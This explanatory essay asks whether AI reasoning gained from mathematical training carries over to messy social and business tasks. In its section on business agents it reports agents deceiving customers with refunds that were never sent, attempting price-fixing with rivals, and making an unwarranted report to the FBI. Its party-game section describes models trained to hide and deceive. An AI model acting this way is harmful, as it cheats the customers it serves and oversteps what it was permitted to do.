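A modern language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, including quarrels, negotiations and letters of condolence. At this stage it is bad at logic. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could write a passable letter of apology but got only 29 percent of two-digit multiplications right. The frame problem hardly arises for such a model. In the stories it learned from, walls do not change colour when someone moves a cup, so they rarely do in the stories it writes.

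A language model can still make mistakes that Dreyfus would have recognised. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about models from early 2025, describes a story in which a character leaves her jacket in a closet and later touches an object that is still in its pocket. For another story, a Claude model suggested that two federal agents pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, although they could have used their own authority.

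Most of a model's skill in logic comes from a later stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics and programming. A common version works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program checks the final answers and scores each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each solution gets a mark that compares it with the others: mark = (score − average score) / standard deviation.
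4. Training makes the text of solutions with positive marks more likely, and the text of solutions with negative marks less likely.

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets a mark of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

The claim that an AGI's strength is logic is partly true of current AI systems. Engineers train them intensively on mathematics and code because a program can check the answers, whereas no simple program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful. But this training starts from a model that has already learned a lot about human affairs.

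### How mathematical training could do harm

Training an AI system on mathematics could make its social skills worse, rather than just leaving them unchanged. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, treat each answer as two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. They prove that, in a simplified model of this process, training on one set of problems also changes which strategies the system chooses on other tasks. The size of the change depends on how similarly the system represents the two tasks internally.

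Suppose training multiplies by nine the odds that a model will calculate instead of asking a question, and a new task has a similarity of 0.5 to the training problem. The odds on the new task then triple, since 9^0.5 = 3. A model that used to ask a question half the time now asks a quarter of the time. This helps if the task needs a calculation, but does harm if a customer's order is ambiguous and the model should ask what the customer meant.

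Cheng and colleagues also looked for such changes in practice by collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model Qwen3-14B, before and after mathematical training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But about one in eight answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in the earlier answers to the same question.

A strategy can also fail to carry over to a very similar task. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to work out a function's input from its output. The model derived the answer step by step on familiar problems, but went back to trying whole answers by brute force on unfamiliar ones in the same format.

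### Does mathematics improve anything else?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to transfer their gains to other areas. To find out why, they trained Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems in two ways, and found that the training method mattered a great deal. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the model's average score fell from 45.7 to 21.1 after it learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, but rose to 53.2 after reinforcement learning.

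The gain from reinforcement is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it came from one test, CoQA, which consists of conversational questions about a passage. The untrained model scored only 10 percent on CoQA, probably in part because its answers were not in the expected form. When Cheng and colleagues later repeated the training with the same model and problems, the CoQA score rose even more, but the average score on the other three tests did not change.

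They also trained Gemma, a model from Google, on the same problems. Some of the results went in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
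| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

The results don't support a general rule about whether mathematical skill carries over. Logic may not even be a single skill. According to *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a small Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised its score on a standard mathematics test by about 20 points in each case, but it hardly improved at logic and puzzles unless it trained on them directly. The gains in mathematics may not show much transfer either. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues raised an older Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points by giving it rewards at random, so almost any training may bring out what such models have already learned.

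Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared mathematical training with training on open-ended conversation. In the second case, a program that predicts which answers people prefer provided the rewards. Both kinds of training raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from about 72 to between 79 and 80 percent. On a test of conversation, the model's win rate rose from 4 to 30 percent after mathematical training and to 61 percent after conversational training. Conversational training therefore did almost as much for mathematics as mathematical training did, but mathematical training brought less than half of the gain in conversation that conversational training did. (Another language model judged the conversations, and such judges tend to favour long answers, as Landgrebe and Smith point out. But the difference remained when Yin and colleagues corrected for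 length.)

*MARO* (2026) also reports that training on simulated social interaction improved mathematical reasoning, and that complex social settings helped more than simple ones. If these results hold for larger models, engineers who want a model that reasons well in general have a reason to train it on messy material as well as mathematics.

Reasoning training may also make a model's social skills more reliable. In a classic test of whether someone can follow another person's beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person being tested must say where Sally will look for it. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that models with reinforcement training do better on such tests because they are more robust, not because they have learned new ways of reasoning. Greater robustness would still be useful, since an assistant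 that understands a client only some of the time is hard to employ.

### Training on social situations

Engineers can also apply reinforcement learning directly to social tasks that have a checkable result. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used party games in which some players have a secret role. In Werewolves, for example, the villagers talk and vote to find the werewolves among them. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge how well a player spoke.

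They trained a small Qwen model on three such games, first on the moves of winning players and then by reinforcement learning. Its opponent was a much larger Gemma model. The Qwen model's win rate rose from 33 to 81 percent on those games, and from 39 to 54 percent on three similar games it had not practised. But when He and colleagues repeated the training, the win rate on the unpractised games rose to 51 percent and then fell to 38 percent, about where it had started.

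Reinforcement raised the model's win rate as the side that looks for a hidden player from 41 to 57 percent against an opponent it had never met in training. As the side that hides, it won 37.5 percent of games against this opponent both before and after, although its success at hiding from Gemma had risen from 52 to 74 percent. So it seems to have learned to find hidden players in general, but to hide only from Gemma. Its results in bluffing games and several other kinds of social game did not change significantly.

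The experiment shows that a model can learn some social skill from wins and losses alone. But the skill did not carry over far beyond the game, and winning a party game is a narrow social success. A shopkeeper who deceived customers as skilfully as someone playing a werewolf might do well for a week but lose those customers once they found out.

### Messy work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, lists 16 features that make a task messy, such as irreversible mistakes, limited resources and no easy way to measure success. METR gave each task one point for each feature it had. The longer tasks in its collection averaged 3.2 points, and none had more than 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra messiness point lowered the agents' success rate by about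 8 percentage points compared with what METR expected from the task's length.

No model completed more than 30 percent of the messier half of METR's tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this result deserved more attention than METR's headline finding, that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. The complaint is reasonable because the messier tasks are more like real work. But METR also found that models had been improving at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks.

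The models in that study are now old. METR (2026) has since used a larger set of tasks to estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, has a "time horizon" of about one hour, meaning it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Sonnet, was over five hours, though METR later found an error that had inflated recent figures by up to 20 percent. These estimates cover all the tasks together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came on messy ones.

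A smaller experiment in the 2025 study helps explain what makes real work difficult. METR asked AI agents and outside programmers to make repairs to its own code. Its staff made the repairs 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders. The easiest job for the staff, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes, but the agents failed at it in all 30 attempts. The agents knew the programming tools better than the outsiders but struggled to keep track of the wider project.

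This supports the claim that long experience with particular people and places helps in messy settings. But skilled human outsiders also lacked that experience, so the staff's advantage came from time on the job rather than from being human. An AI agent could gain the same advantage if it could remember months of work on the same project.

### Agents in business

Running a business adds customers and suppliers, who may try to cheat. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its runs varied greatly. In one, it wrongly concluded that the business had closed and reported the continuing fee to the FBI as a crime.

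A harder version, released in November 2025, simulated a year of trading with dishonest suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Opus 4.6 also used methods that would have got a real shop into trouble, such as promising customers refunds that it never sent and, in a version with competing machines, trying to fix prices with its rivals.

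In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first trial, in spring 2025, the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and lost money. It also told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

In the second trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools and a second agent as their manager. Losing weeks became rare, but the shop's agent was still easy to mislead. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone told it that a 1958 law forbids trading in onion futures. When the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the agent in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more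 than $1,000 in debt.

These failures don't seem to come from faulty logic alone. Anthropic blamed them partly on training models to be helpful, which made the agent try to please customers. It also found that simple procedures helped a great deal, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Human shopkeepers need procedures too, but few would make mistakes like giving a reporter a PlayStation.

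### Research without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that few people can do. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using a GPT-5.6 model, ended similarly.

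This is what we would expect from the argument from poor transfer. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a finding is worth publishing, so reinforcement learning is better suited to teaching models to write working code than to produce publishable findings. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been strict judges of other answers to their own questions. Human researchers also get many papers rejected. A fairer comparison would include papers by people given the same questions, and judges who did not know which papers came from agents.

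### Unfamiliar games

The essay on reasoning failures argued that language models cannot cope with real novelty. It added that if models later solved the essay's examples, this would prove nothing, because companies could train models on them. So a better test would use problems that no model had seen before.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to this. It consists of simple computer games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The player has to find out by experiment what each move does and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. The foundation does not publish the games it uses for official scores.

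The best AI score at the release was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. These figures come from the foundation's own tests, and the September test used its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's record of the game. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect how much the model appears to understand.

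A rise of more than 60 points in six months is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems can only repeat patterns from their training. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, but the models still had to work out the rules of games they had never seen.

But the games leave out most of what makes social life difficult. They involve no other people, so nobody lies to the player, takes offence or changes behaviour in response to a move. The rules stay the same while the player learns them, and each game has a definite goal that can be discovered. A new manager at a failing restaurant may have to decide whether the goal is to save the business or to close it fairly, while the staff disagree and the chef threatens to leave. She also can't start over if she insults the chef.

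### Contaminated tests

Landgrebe and Smith object that test results generally exaggerate what AI can do, because the questions and answers leak into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real projects. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious faults in at least 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some official solutions from memory, and it stopped reporting results on the benchmark. In September the research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed.

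Remembering a solution inflates a model's score, while a faulty test lowers it by rejecting a correct solution. About 82 problems, a sixth of the whole set, had faulty tests, which could hide a good deal of real ability. The audit shows that the scores are unreliable, but not that the true scores would all be lower.

Landgrebe and Smith also mention SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit leaks. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at its release, compared with more than 70 percent for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder. Scores have risen since, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported about 56 percent for GPT-5.2 on the public part of the test.

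Their objection applies most clearly to the experiments on mathematical training, which used public tests. Comparing a model with itself before and after training removes some of the distortion, but the random-reward experiment shows that large gains can remain even when the training teaches nothing new. The objection hardly applies to Project Vend, the repairs to METR's own code or the unpublished research questions, because no answers to them could have leaked. Models also had no access to the scored games in ARC-AGI-3. The least contaminated evidence therefore includes both some of the worst failures and the fastest improvement.

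Contamination can also make transfer look worse than it is. Suppose a model scores 90 percent in mathematics partly because its training data included the answers, and would otherwise score 70. If it succeeds at 30 percent of messy tasks, the real gap is 40 points, not 60.

### A gap that closes and a gap that stays

If AI remains worse at messy tasks than at tidy ones, its performance on messy tasks might reach a ceiling while its performance on tidy ones continues to rise, or both might keep improving with messy tasks always some way behind. Only a ceiling would support the claim that an AGI will do poorly in messy settings. If messy tasks merely lag, AI will reach any given level of skill at them later than at tidy ones.

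METR's figures allow a rough estimate of such a lag. In 2025 it found that AI agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for writing software, a gap of roughly five to seven doublings. If both horizons double every seven months, screen use lags software by three to four years. If both double every three months, as software horizons have done more recently, the lag is about a year and a half. In either case the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, but the horizon for screen use eventually reaches the current horizon for software.

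So far, AI systems' skill on messy tasks mostly seems to lag behind their skill in logic, and in places the gap seems to be closing. Models improved at similar rates on METR's messier and tidier tasks. Profits on the harder version of Vending-Bench rose within a few months, and Claude's real shop stopped losing money most weeks. On unfamiliar games, most of the gap between AI systems and people disappeared between March and September 2026. None of these results shows a ceiling, though the messiest of METR's tasks was much tidier than most jobs.

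The case for a lasting gap is strongest where reinforcement learning has few results to learn from. A model can learn from a million games of Werewolves, but it can't practice by reforming a million tax systems. The case is also strong where people actively try to deceive the model, since the small Qwen model learned to hide from one opponent without getting better at hiding from another. It is still unclear whether the gap will also last in research, because Kirgis and colleagues tested only one generation of models. Repeating their experiment with each new generation would show whether the agents' papers were getting closer to acceptance.
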